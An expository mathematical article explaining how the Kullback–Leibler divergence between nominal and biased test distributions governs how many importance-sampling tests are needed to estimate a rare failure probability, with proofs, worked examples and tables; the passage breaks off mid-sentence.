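# How the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and the biased test distribution sets the number of tests needed to estimate a rare failure risk

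## What is being estimated, and why test under the wrong distribution on purpose?

Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. Engineers use it to estimate how often a system fails when failures are too rare to wait for. They run the system under conditions that produce more failures than ordinary use, then multiply each result by a correction factor. The number of tests they need depends on how much the two distributions differ, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

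A test here means one run of the system under randomly drawn conditions, including any randomness inside the run. What is drawn depends on the system. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, push a robot to see whether it falls over, and the draw can include the location, strength and direction of the push. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, treat the whole random course of a simulation as a single draw. For a language model, the draw can be the text of an answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample answers to a fixed query and have a second model judge whether each is harmful.

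The nominal distribution, written p, is the distribution of test conditions under which someone wants to know the risk. For vehicles, as Capito and colleagues note, it is often a model of ordinary driving that researchers have fitted to large records of human drivers. Let f(x) equal 1 if the system fails under conditions x and 0 if it does not, and let A, the failure set, contain every x with f(x) = 1. The failure probability is then the average of f under p:

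P(A) = Σ p(x) f(x)

with an integral in place of the sum when conditions vary continuously. Everything here is relative to p. The same car has one failure probability on dry motorways and another in city snow, and a tester who starts from a poor model of the traffic will get an accurate answer to the wrong question.

Estimating P(A) is also a different task from finding a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, lists it separately from searching for any failure and from searching for the most likely one. A single crash in simulation proves that P(A) is above zero, at least in the discrete case, but doesn't show whether it is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

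### The cost of direct Monte Carlo

The obvious procedure is to draw n tests from p itself, count the failures and divide by n. This is direct Monte Carlo. Writing P for P(A), the result of one test has variance P(1 − P), so the average of n independent tests has standard error √(P(1 − P)/n). The standard error is the typical gap between estimate and truth if the tester repeated the whole campaign many times. Dividing it by P gives the relative standard error:

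√((1 − P)/(nP))

For a relative standard error of 10%, n must be about 100/P, which is ten million tests if P is 1 in 100,000. Ten million tests produce about 100 failures, and a count of 100 fluctuates by about its square root, 10, which is 10% of the count. The precision depends on the number of failures, and nearly all of the tests are successes that add almost nothing to it.

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, applies the same calculation to a probability of one in a billion, which requires about a hundred billion tests. Even in computer simulation, that many tests is not always feasible. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, mention industrial codes that take up to several days of processor time per evaluation. At one day per run, ten million runs would take more than 27,000 years of computing.

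Smaller budgets give poor estimates. If P is 1 in 100,000 and the tester runs 100,000 tests, they will see one failure on average, but they have a 37% chance of seeing none and estimating the risk as zero.

### Absolute and relative error

Whether that zero is a bad answer depends on whether one measures absolute or relative error. The absolute error is the difference between the estimate and P(A), and the relative error is that difference divided by P(A).

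An absolute error tolerance larger than P(A) carries no information about how small the risk is. Suppose the tolerance is 0.001 and the true P(A) is 0.00001. A tester can meet this tolerance by answering "zero" without running any tests. Ten direct tests are enough to bring the absolute standard error down to 0.001, but they will almost certainly show no failure.

Such a tolerance can hide large practical differences. Angell and colleagues give the example of a language model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, or about one harmful answer a day. A chance of one in ten thousand would mean about a hundred a day, even though both probabilities are within 0.001 of zero.

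For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, set a stricter standard than small absolute error. They require the ratio of the estimate to the true probability to be close to 1. An estimate of zero then has a relative error of 100%, however small P(A) is. Relative error is what matters for rare failures, so any test budget based on absolute error alone is suspect.

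### Importance sampling and its weights

Since the failures carry the information, the tester can try to produce more of them. Importance sampling draws the tests from a second distribution, the importance distribution q, which puts more probability on dangerous conditions. A plain count of failures would now be far too high. To correct it, the tester multiplies each result by a weight,

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

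and averages f(x)w(x) over the n tests. A failure that q makes fifty times more common than p does counts for one fiftieth of a failure.

The weighted average is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly P(A). The proof takes two lines. For one test from q,

expected value of f(x)w(x) = Σ q(x) · f(x) · p(x)/q(x)

= Σ p(x) f(x) = P(A).

The q multiplying the fraction cancels the q in its denominator. The result holds for every n, even n = 1, because an average of n such terms has the same expected value as one term.

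The cancellation works only where q(x) is above zero. If the system fails under a condition that has positive probability under p but zero under q, the sum omits that condition and the estimate converges to a value below P(A) as tests are added. So q must be positive wherever p is positive and the system fails. Testers seldom know beforehand where the system fails, so Owen's "safe harbour" is to keep q positive wherever p is. Angell and colleagues impose this stricter condition on their language models.

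Importance sampling began in a group studying how thick shields weaken neutron and gamma radiation. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, found the classical formula in a paper by one member, Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, dated 14 June 1949. Another member, Gerald Goertzel, set out the same idea a week later. They first called it "quota sampling", a term statisticians already used for something else, and the name "importance sampling" appeared in print in 1950. The statistician W. Edwards Deming remarked at the time that survey samplers had known the method for years. Later users applied it to other rare events, including insurers' insolvencies, power cuts and crashes of automated vehicles.

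### An example by hand

A hypothetical robot walks across a floor that is dry, wet, oily or icy. It stays upright on dry and wet floors and always falls on oily and icy ones. The tester chooses the test distribution q so that all four floors are equally likely.

| Floor | p | q | Weight p/q | Robot falls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.950 | 0.25 | 3.8 | no |
| Wet | 0.040 | 0.25 | 0.16 | no |
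| Oily | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.032 | yes |
| Icy | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.008 | yes |

The true failure probability is 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.01. (With four floors a tester would simply try each one and add up. With millions of possible conditions that is no longer an option, but the arithmetic stays the same.)

Suppose 20 tests from q turn out to be 6 dry, 5 wet, 4 oily and 5 icy. Nine of the 20 end in a fall, so the raw failure rate is 45%. The weighted estimate is

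(4 × 0.032 + 5 × 0.008)/20 = 0.0084

which is 16% too low. Tests without a fall contribute zero whatever their weight. Twenty direct tests would most likely have shown no fall at all.

Reducing the relative standard error to 10% takes 172 tests under the biased distribution, compared with 9,900 under direct Monte Carlo. The average square of one weighted result is 0.25 × 0.032² + 0.25 × 0.008² = 0.000272. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.0001, leaves a variance of 0.000172. Dividing this by P(A)² gives 1.72, and dividing again by 0.1² gives 172.

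A worse choice of q can make the estimate badly wrong. If the tester leaves out ice and uses probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0, the estimate settles at 0.008, and the tester can't tell from the results that a fifth of the risk is missing. The estimate can also go wrong if q includes everything but gives oil, the most common cause of falls, a probability of only 0.001, with 0.499 on ice and 0.25 on each of the others. An oily floor then has a weight of 8. In about nine out of ten campaigns of 100 tests, no oily floor appears and the estimate is near 0.002, a fifth of the true risk. In the remaining campaigns, an oily floor appears and the estimate jumps to 0.08 or more. The average over all campaigns is still exactly 0.01, but that is little help to a tester who can run only one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this fault under-coverage and warns that it can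 ruin an estimate even when q produces plenty of failures.

Owen gives a less tidy example, a software project of ten tasks that should take 15 days if all goes to plan. Each task's duration is random, with a long tail, and the aim is to estimate the probability that the project takes more than 70 days. Direct sampling produced 2 overruns in 10,000 runs, an estimate of 0.0002. Owen then tried importance sampling with every task's average duration multiplied by four, but one of the 10,000 runs carried 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, where a delay holds up the whole project, worked much better. With 200,000 runs, it gave an estimate of 0.000032 with a standard error of about 1%, which showed that the direct estimate was about six times too high. Direct sampling would have needed roughly 250 million runs to reach the same standard error.

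### The Kullback–Leibler divergence

Both of Owen's importance distributions made overruns more common, and only one was any use. What separates a good q from a bad one is how the weights behave, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence condenses that behaviour into one number. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, under *Kullback–Leibler information*, refers to a 1951 paper by Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler and gives the general formula, which for discrete conditions reads

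D(p||q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

The ratio inside the logarithm is the weight, so D(p||q) is the average logarithm of the weight under p, although the tests come from q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of the two distributions matters. For the robot with four equally likely floors,

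D(p||q) = 0.95 log 3.8 + 0.04 log 0.16 + 0.008 log 0.032 + 0.002 log 0.008 ≈ 1.16 nats.

Swapping the two distributions gives D(q||p) ≈ 2.19 nats, nearly twice as much, because the average is now taken under q instead of p. Almost all of p's probability is on the dry floor, where the two distributions differ by a factor of 3.8, while half of q's is on oil and ice, where they differ by factors of 31 and 125.

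For the q that leaves out ice, D(p||q) is infinite because the denominator of p(x)/q(x) is zero for ice, but D(q||p) is only 1.82 nats. A tester who mistakenly computed D(q||p) instead would get no warning that the estimate omits a fifth of the risk.

In D(p||q), the distribution of interest, p, comes first and the distribution that supplies the tests, q, comes second. Notation varies enough to cause mistakes. Chatterjee and Diaconis, for example, write ν for the distribution of interest and μ for the sampling distribution, so their D(ν||μ) is D(p||q) here. They proved that the number of tests needed grows roughly as the exponential of the divergence in this direction, though for a rare failure p must be replaced by its restriction to the failure set.

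## Why does the number of tests grow as the exponential of the divergence?

The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis covers the average of any function f under p, not only a failure count. Here, I denotes the true average Σ p(x) f(x), Î the weighted estimate from n tests drawn from q, w the weight p/q, and L the overall divergence D(p||q). One part of the theorem covers n above exp(L), and the other covers n below it.

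If n = exp(L + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

average of |Î − I| ≤ ‖f‖ · ( e^(−t/4) + 2√P_p(log w > L + t/2) ).

Here ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under p, and P_p is probability when conditions are drawn from p, in this case the probability that the log-weight exceeds L by more than t/2.

For budgets below exp(L), take f to be 1 everywhere. The true average is then 1, and the estimate is simply the mean of the n weights. If n = exp(L − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

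P(Î ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P_p(log w ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

Each unit of t multiplies or divides the number of tests by e, about 2.7. Suppose the log-weight falls more than 3 below L only 5% of the time, and the tester runs exp(L)/400 tests, so that t is about 6. The chance that the estimate reaches half the true value is then at most 0.05 + 0.05/0.5, or 15%.

### The intuition

L is the average log-weight under p, so a typical condition drawn from p has a weight of around e^L. Since the weight is p/q, such a condition is e^L times less common under q than under p. Let S be the set of all conditions with a weight of about e^L. Then

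q(S) ≈ p(S)/e^L ≤ 1/e^L,

and the tester has to wait at least about e^L tests for the first one.

If S holds most of p's probability, most of the estimate has to come from tests that land in S. Until one does, the estimate contains only the smaller weights and is too low. Each test that lands there adds e^L/n, which exceeds the whole true value when n is much smaller than e^L. Most short campaigns therefore underestimate the risk, and a few greatly overestimate it, as in the robot example where oily floors were rare under q. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the systematic underestimation to not yet having sampled the weights that carry most of the mass.

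The same effect appears in physics when a free-energy difference is estimated by repeating a process many times and averaging an exponential of the work it takes. According to *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values*, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the average work dissipated when the process runs in reverse, not forwards. The reverse process corresponds to p and the forward process to q, so the order matters, as it does in D(p||q).

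### The proof for budgets above exp(L)

A few enormous weights can make the variance of the estimate huge or infinite. Chatterjee and Diaconis avoid this by removing those weights, bounding the variance of what remains, and showing that the removed part is small.

Let n = exp(L + t) and set the cut-off at a = exp(L + t/2), which is smaller than n by a factor of e^(t/2). Let h equal f wherever the weight is at most a, and 0 elsewhere. The cut exists only in the proof, and the tester still uses every weight. Writing Î(f) and I(f) for the estimate and the true average of f, and likewise for h, the triangle inequality gives

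|Î(f) − I(f)| ≤ |I(f) − I(h)| + |Î(f) − Î(h)| + |Î(h) − I(h)|.

The change in the true average, |I(f) − I(h)|, comes entirely from conditions with a weight above a. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the root mean squares. Applied to f and the indicator of w > a, it gives

|I(f) − I(h)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √P_p(w > a).

The change in the estimate, |Î(f) − Î(h)|, comes from tests whose weight exceeds a. Its expected size is at most the average of w|f| under q over the conditions where w > a. Because q · w = p, this equals the average of |f| under p over the same conditions. The same bound therefore applies, which accounts for the factor of 2 in the theorem.

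What remains is the ordinary sampling error of h. The expected error of an average of n independent terms is at most its standard error, so

average of |Î(h) − I(h)| ≤ √(average of w²h² under q / n).

One of the two factors of w is at most a, and the other turns the average under q into an average under p, so the right-hand side is at most ‖f‖ · √(a/n) = ‖f‖ · e^(−t/4). Adding the three bounds gives the result.

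### The proof for budgets below exp(L)

Now let n = exp(L − t) and a = exp(L − t/2), so n is smaller than a by a factor of e^(t/2). The argument uses Markov's inequality twice: a non-negative quantity with average m exceeds a with probability at most m/a.

The weights have mean 1 under q, so a single test has a weight above a with probability at most 1/a. The probability that at least one of the n tests does is therefore at most n/a = e^(−t/2).

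If no test has a weight above a, the estimate equals the average of the weights with any above a counted as zero. That average has expected value P_p(w ≤ a), again because q · w = p. By Markov's inequality, the average reaches 1 − δ with probability at most P_p(w ≤ a)/(1 − δ). The estimate can reach 1 − δ only if a weight above a appears or this average reaches 1 − δ, so adding the two probabilities gives the bound.

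A variance calculation could not have proved this half, because a large variance does not show that a campaign of n tests will fail. Chatterjee and Diaconis point out that an estimate can have a very large variance and still nearly always be close to the truth.

### An example with 100 coin tosses

Chatterjee and Diaconis work through the case of two binomial distributions. Toss a coin 100 times and count the heads. Under p the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, but the tests come from q, a fair coin. A test with x heads has the weight

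w(x) = (0.7/0.5)^x · (0.3/0.5)^(100 − x),

so every extra head multiplies the weight by 7/3. The average number of heads under p is 70, which gives

L = 70 log 1.4 + 30 log 0.6 ≈ 8.23 nats,

and exp(L) is about 3,700. That is also the weight of a test with exactly 70 heads. Such a test has a probability of 8.7% under p, and under q it occurs about once in 43,000 tests, which is 3,700 divided by 0.087.

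The number of heads under p has a standard deviation of 4.58. Multiplying by log(7/3), about 0.85, gives the log-weight a standard deviation of 3.88. One standard deviation therefore changes the number of tests by a factor of e^3.88, or about 50, in either direction, so the threshold of 3,700 tests is spread over a range from roughly 80 to 180,000.

The table shows typical results across this zone, calculated from exact binomial probabilities. The quantity to estimate is the constant 1, so the right answer is known. For each budget, the table lists a number of heads that most campaigns never reach, the share of campaigns that stay below it, and the average estimate in those campaigns.

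| Tests | Heads not reached | Share of campaigns | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65 | 87% | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 82% | 0.29 |
| 3,700 | 70 | 86% | 0.45 |
| 180,000 | 74 | 86% | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 76 | 91% | 0.89 |

At 3,700 tests, 86% of campaigns still give an estimate below half the true value. The other 14% average about 4.5 times the true value, which brings the overall average back to the true value. So exp(L) marks the middle of the transition, and a tester who stops there will usually get an estimate that is much too low.

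The variance formula gives a much larger number of tests. The variance of a single weight is 1.16^100 − 1, or about 2.8 million, so a tester would need 2.8 million tests to reduce the standard error to 1, which is 100% of the true value. Most campaigns of that size have a much smaller error. In 93% of them, no test reaches 77 heads, and their estimates average 0.92. The variance is so large because of results around 84 heads, but the fair coin gives 84 or more heads only about once in 770 billion tests.

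The gap widens as the system grows. With 1,000 tosses instead of 100, exp(L) is about 10^36 and the variance formula gives about 10^64. In other cases the variance formula gives no finite number. If p is a normal distribution with variance 1 and q has the same mean and variance 1/2, the variance of the weights is infinite, but L is only 0.15.

The theorem gives only a loose bound on the error. With 610 million tests in the coin example (t = 12), its bound on the average error is 0.49. Li and colleagues note that the square root is unnecessary when f is 1, which lowers the bound to 0.15, but the true standard error is only about 0.07. The bound also shrinks slowly, because its leading term falls as the fourth root of n. Halving that term takes 16 times as many tests, while halving a standard error takes four times as many. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they wanted matching upper and lower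 limits on the number of tests and did not try to find the best error bounds.

### How sharp is the threshold?

Both halves of the theorem include the probability that the log-weight is far from its mean under p. If s is the typical size of the log-weight's fluctuations, the bounds become small only when t is several times s, so the theorem does not show whether a number of tests between roughly exp(L − s) and exp(L + s) is enough. The theorem is most useful when s is small compared with L, which is the concentration condition. Chatterjee and Diaconis find that large systems often meet it.

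For 10,000 coin tosses, L is 823 and s is 39. The threshold is around 10^357, and one standard deviation changes it by a factor of about 10^17. That factor is much larger than with 100 tosses, but s has fallen from 47% of the exponent L to 5%. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore describe the cut-off as one on the logarithmic scale. With 100 tosses, L gives a tester only a rough order of magnitude for the number of tests needed.

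Another of their examples has a much sharper threshold. It uses the paths from the bottom left corner to the top right corner of a square grid, with m steps on each side, that only go up or right. Under p, every path is equally likely. Under q, a coin toss decides each step until the path reaches the top or right edge, after which the rest is forced. Here exp(L) is about √(πm)/4, and s stays around 1 however large the grid is. For m = 10,000, the threshold is about 44 tests, although the grid has more than 10^6000 paths. The size of the space affects the number of tests only through how much p and q differ.

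*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) settles what happens inside the undecided band. For a sequence of problems that may become larger or rarer, each with its own number of tests n, the ratio of the estimate to the truth converges to 1 if and only if w/n converges to 0 for conditions drawn from p. This means n has to be much larger than nearly all of the weights that p produces, not just larger than a typical one.

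When the log-weight is roughly normal, as it is for many coin tosses, this rules out any budget of the form exp(L + c·s) with a fixed c. Repeating the cut-off argument with a = n shows that the estimate instead ends up near the probability that a standard normal variable is below c, which is 0.16 for c = −1, 0.5 for c = 0 and 0.84 for c = 1. The corresponding campaigns of 100 tosses gave 0.12, 0.45 and 0.78. For a reliable estimate, the exponent has to exceed L by several standard deviations.

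Beh and colleagues also show that only large weights can cause a serious mismatch between L and the number of tests. Weights below 1 have negative logarithms, but under p they can lower L by at most 1 nat in total.

Large weights can cause much larger errors. *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (Flamich and Wells, 2024) describes a case in which the log-weight under p is either zero or some value above L. If L is 8.23, as in the coin example, half of p's probability could have a log-weight of 0 and the other half a log-weight of 16.46. Under q, about half of the tests then fall on conditions that never occur under p and have a weight of zero. Conditions with the larger log-weight turn up only once in 28 million tests. After 3,700 tests the estimate is almost certainly within 0.03 of 0.5, and it stays near 0.5 until the tester has run millions more.

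The heavy part can also be smaller and heavier. If it has 10% of p's probability, its log-weight can be as high as 82.3 for the same L, and it then appears under q about once in 5 × 10^36 tests. A few hundred tests then give an estimate of about 0.9. That is enough for a tester who can accept an error of 10%, but one who needs 5% could not run enough tests. L is 8.23 in both cases, so the divergence alone doesn't determine how many tests are enough.

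It does still give an upper limit. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, prove that about

exp(c·L/ε)/ε

tests are enough to estimate the constant 1 to within a relative error of ε, where c is a fixed constant. The tester splits the tests into groups, averages the weights within each group and takes the median of those averages. They also construct cases in which no method can do substantially better. The two-valued example has the same form: a heavy part with probability ε can have a log-weight of L/ε, and the wait for it is then exp(L/ε)/ε tests.

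So without concentration, the exponent is proportional to L/ε instead of L, and it grows as the tolerated error shrinks. Flamich and Wells tried to repair the original theorem by capping the large weights at a instead of removing them. Their bound is never worse than the original. But if the tester knows only L, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 still takes roughly exp(800L) tests, far more than Block and Shetty need.

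### Which quantities need this many tests?

The lower half of the theorem is about the constant 1, which Chatterjee and Diaconis chose because it is the worst case. A tester has no need to estimate it, since the answer is known. Its estimate matters because a mean weight far below 1 means that the tests have missed most of p's probability. (In statistics and physics the same calculation can have a practical purpose: the total may be an unknown normalizing constant, as it is in Block and Shetty's work.)

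Other quantities can need far fewer tests. In the coin example, the probability that the biased coin gives 60 heads or fewer is 2.1%. The fair coin gives such results very often, and their weights are all below 0.8, so 1,000 tests estimate this probability with a relative standard error of about 14%. From the same 1,000 tests, the estimate of the constant 1 averages 0.29 in four campaigns out of five. The missing weights belong to results with many heads, which don't affect the probability of getting 60 or fewer.

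Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n does not avoid the problem. Statisticians often do this when they know the weights only up to a constant factor, and it always gives the correct estimate for the constant 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar threshold for this version, but the estimate fails for a different quantity. One such quantity in the coin example is the probability of 67 heads or fewer. Its true value is 0.29, but in 82% of campaigns with 1,000 tests no result exceeds 67 heads, so the estimate is exactly 1. The same missing results that make the plain estimate too low can therefore make this one too high.

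Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives a lower limit on the number of tests without assuming concentration. When the weights of n tests are scaled to sum to 1, their divergence from equal weights is at most log n, which occurs when one test has all the weight. If the estimate is working, this divergence should be close to D(p||q), but it cannot reach that value if log n is smaller than D(p||q).

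In the precise version, let ε and δ be positive tolerances and suppose that

n < exp((L − δ)/(1 + ε))/(1 + ε).

Then, with probability at least one half, either the mean weight exceeds 1 by more than ε or the estimate of the average log-weight is off by more than δ. In the coin example, with ε and δ both set to 0.1, the limit is about 1,470 tests. The result doesn't show which of the two estimates is off, and it doesn't apply to every quantity a tester might want to estimate.

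L can be badly misleading for a failure probability. The theorem limits only the absolute error, and ‖f‖ is √P(A). If P(A) is 1 in 100,000, ‖f‖ is about 0.003, more than 300 times the risk. The plainest case is direct Monte Carlo, where q equals p, every weight is 1, L is zero and exp(L) is 1, or a single test. That test estimates the constant 1 perfectly, but it has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of showing a failure.

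## Which divergence counts when the failure is rare?

For a rare failure, the tester has to replace p by the failure-conditioned distribution p_A. This is the nominal distribution restricted to failures and rescaled so that it sums to one:

p_A(x) = p(x)/P(A) if the system fails under x, and 0 otherwise.

The walking robot falls only on oily and icy floors, so its p_A is 0.8 on oil (0.008/0.01) and 0.2 on ice. The divergence L_A = D(p_A||q), which is the average of log(p_A/q) under p_A, sets the number of tests.

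The distribution p_A is also the best possible importance distribution. If the tester could set q = p_A, every test would fail and every weight would equal P(A), so a single test would give the exact answer. But *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires already knowing P(A).

With q = p_A, the failure-conditioned divergence is zero and exp(L_A) is 1, which is correct. But the overall divergence D(p||q) is infinite, because p_A gives safe conditions zero probability. Ranking importance distributions by overall divergence would therefore put p_A, the ideal one, last.

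### The theorem for relative error

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate theorem for rare events. It uses the scaled weight w_A(x) = p_A(x)/q(x), which is w(x)/P(A) for a failure and zero for a safe condition. Pr_A stands for probability under p_A.

If n = exp(L_A + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

average of |Î/P(A) − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr_A(log w_A > L_A + t/2).

If n = exp(L_A − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

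P(Î/P(A) ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + Pr_A(log w_A ≤ L_A − t/2)/(1 − δ).

Both statements are about the ratio of the estimate to the true risk, so they limit relative error. Neither contains the factor ‖f‖, which made the general theorem so weak for small probabilities.

The proof takes one line, given the general theorem. Dividing the estimate by P(A) gives

Î/P(A) = (1/n) Σ f(x_i) w(x_i)/P(A) = (1/n) Σ w_A(x_i),

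where x_1 to x_n are the tests. The right-hand side is the importance sampling estimate of the constant 1 when the distribution of interest is p_A, so the general theorem applies with p_A in place of p.

This also makes the lower half of the general theorem useful to a tester, because the constant 1 is now the true risk divided by itself. If the mean scaled weight is 0.3, the estimated risk is 30% of the true risk.

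Concentration is still required, but now of log w_A under p_A, so the weights of safe conditions no longer matter, however much they vary. The exact condition of Beh and colleagues changes in the same way. The estimate is reliable if n is much larger than w(x)/P(A) for nearly all failures x. Suppose P(A) is 1 in 100,000 and the tester can run 1,000 tests. Then w(x) must be far below nP(A) = 0.01, so q must make nearly every kind of failure much more than 100 times as common as it is under p.

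*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) derives the same critical sample size in a different way and also describes how estimates behave with fewer tests than that.

### Direct Monte Carlo as a check

For direct Monte Carlo, the overall divergence wrongly suggested that a single test was enough. With the failure-conditioned divergence, the scaled weight of every failure is p_A(x)/p(x) = 1/P(A). Its logarithm is constant, so

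L_A = log(1/P(A)) and exp(L_A) = 1/P(A).

For a risk of 1 in 100,000, the critical sample size is 100,000 tests, the average number needed to see one failure. As Li and colleagues note, the log-weight doesn't fluctuate here, so the probability terms in the theorem vanish and only e^(−t/4) and e^(−t/2) remain.

The threshold is therefore as sharp as the theorem allows, but a relative standard error of 10% still takes about 100 times that many tests. The theorem's bound on the average error is then 0.32, about as loose as in the coin example.

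### Missing failures and sampling the wrong ones

A biased distribution can waste tests because too few of them fail or because they fail under the wrong conditions. L_A splits exactly into two parts, one for each problem.

Let q(A) be the probability that a test drawn from q fails, and let q_A be q restricted to failures and rescaled. For any failure x, q(x) = q(A) · q_A(x), so

log(p_A(x)/q(x)) = log(1/q(A)) + log(p_A(x)/q_A(x)).

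Averaging both sides under p_A gives

D(p_A||q) = log(1/q(A)) + D(p_A||q_A).

Beh and colleagues prove this identity in the course of comparing importance sampling with direct Monte Carlo. Its exponential form is easier to read:

critical sample size = 1/q(A) × exp(D(p_A||q_A)).

The first factor is the average number of tests per failure. The second is the critical number of failures, which is roughly how many failures the tester has to collect before they represent the failures that p would produce. Under direct Monte Carlo, the second factor is 1 because failures drawn from p already have the right mix, so the number of tests needed depends only on the first factor.

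The table applies this to the robot with four choices of q. The first makes all floors equally likely, and the second gives oil a probability of only 0.001 and ice 0.499. Both appeared earlier. The third is p itself. The fourth matches p on dry and wet floors and has the same total failure probability of 0.01, but it gives oil only 0.00001 and ice 0.00999.

| Choice of q | exp of overall divergence | Tests per failure | Critical number of failures | Critical sample size |
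|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal floors | 3.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Little oil | 3.3 | 2 | 87 | 175 |
| p itself | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| p with little oil | 1.05 | 100 | 152 | 15,200 |

The first two rows have the same failure rate and almost the same overall divergence, yet their critical sample sizes differ by a factor of more than 70. In the second row, half of all tests end in a fall, nearly always on ice, but four fifths of the real risk comes from oil. Even 175 tests is an optimistic estimate, because the weights for oil and ice differ so much that the log-weight is far from concentrated. About 84% of 175-test campaigns include no test on an oily floor.

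Because D(p_A||q_A) can't be negative, the critical sample size is always at least 1/q(A). A q with a critical sample size of 50 therefore produces a failure at least once in 50 tests on average. But a q that produces failures this often can have a larger critical sample size, and Beh and colleagues show that the expected number of failures can grow without limit while the estimate does not converge to the true risk.

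Importance sampling can also be worse than direct Monte Carlo. In the last row, sampling from the fourth q takes about 150 times as many tests as sampling from p.

### How little the overall divergence guarantees

The fourth q is also nearly indistinguishable from p by its overall divergence, which is only 0.05 nats. To see how this can happen, split the overall divergence in the same way. Let p_S and q_S be the two distributions restricted to safe conditions and rescaled. Then

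D(p||q) = d + P(A) · D(p_A||q_A) + (1 − P(A)) · D(p_S||q_S),

where d is the divergence between two coins that land on "fail" with probabilities P(A) and q(A). None of the three terms can be negative, so

D(p_A||q_A) ≤ D(p||q)/P(A).

The overall divergence divided by P(A) is an upper bound on D(p_A||q_A), which measures how wrong the mix of failures is. If the failure probability is 1 in 100,000 and the overall divergence is just 0.01 nats, this bound is 1,000 nats. The corresponding number of failures is e^1000, or about 10^434, which is far too many for the bound to be useful.

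This bound can't be improved in general, because it becomes an equality when q agrees with p on safe conditions and in the total probability of failure, which makes d and the last term both zero. This happens for the fourth robot distribution, where 0.0503/0.01 gives 5.03 nats, whose exponential is the 152 in the table.

The same formula shows why a large overall divergence may be harmless. When failures are rare, the last term has a factor close to 1, and it measures only how much q distorts the distribution of safe conditions. A tester can distort that distribution freely because safe conditions add nothing to the estimate.

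### A normal distribution with failures above 4

Suppose one number x describes the test condition, for instance the strength of a gust in standard units. Under p it has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the system fails if x is 4 or more. The failure probability is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 31,600. The tester draws from a normal distribution with the same variance and mean 4, so half of the tests fail. The weight is

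w(x) = exp(8 − 4x).

The overall divergence is the average of 8 − 4x under p. Since x averages 0, this is 8 nats, and its exponential is about 2,980.

For the failure-conditioned divergence, the average runs over failures only. Failures under p cluster just above the limit, with an average x of 4.226. Adding log(1/P(A)), which is 10.36, gives

L_A = 10.36 + 8 − 4 × 4.226 ≈ 1.46 nats,

and exp(L_A) is about 4.3. Of this, a factor of 2 is for tests that don't fail, and a factor of 2.15 is for the mismatch between the failures under q and those under p.

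The figure of 2,980 indicates how many tests it takes to represent p as a whole, including the conditions near 0, where p puts most of its probability and q almost none, even though the system never fails there.

The critical sample size of 4.3 is again only the middle of a transition. The log-weight has a standard deviation of 0.86 under p_A, so one standard deviation changes the number of tests by a factor of about 2.4. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 450 tests, compared with 3.2 million for direct Monte Carlo.

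Moving the mean of q shows how the two divergences behave.

| Mean of q | exp of overall divergence | Tests per failure | Critical number of failures | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 31,600 | 1 | 31,600 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 44 | 1.1 | 50 |
| 3 | 90 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 2,980 | 2 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 268,000 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 66 million | 1.02 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 79 trillion | 1.00 | 5,200 | 5,200 |

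As the mean of the test distribution rises from 0 to 4, the overall divergence rises but the number of tests needed falls, so a tester who minimised the divergence would end up back at direct Monte Carlo. Beyond a mean of about 4.2, the number of tests needed rises again. With a mean of 8, nearly every test fails, but the failures come mostly from extreme gusts with x near 8, which almost never happen, whereas nearly all real failures have x between 4 and 5.

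The critical sample size also grows slowly as the failure becomes rarer, provided that q shifts toward the rarer failures. If the system fails only at 8 or more and q has mean 8, the failure is about 50 billion times rarer than before. The critical sample size rises only from 4.3 to 7.7, while the exponential of the overall divergence rises from 2,980 to 79 trillion. Li and colleagues prove similarly slow growth for a broad class of problems with one most likely way to fail.

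A second way to fail can undo all of this. Lorek and colleagues use a two-sided version as a toy problem, in which the system fails if x is beyond 4 in either direction. If the tester overlooks the negative side and keeps q at mean 4, half of the tests still fail and the overall divergence is still 8 nats. But the average x among failures is now 0, and

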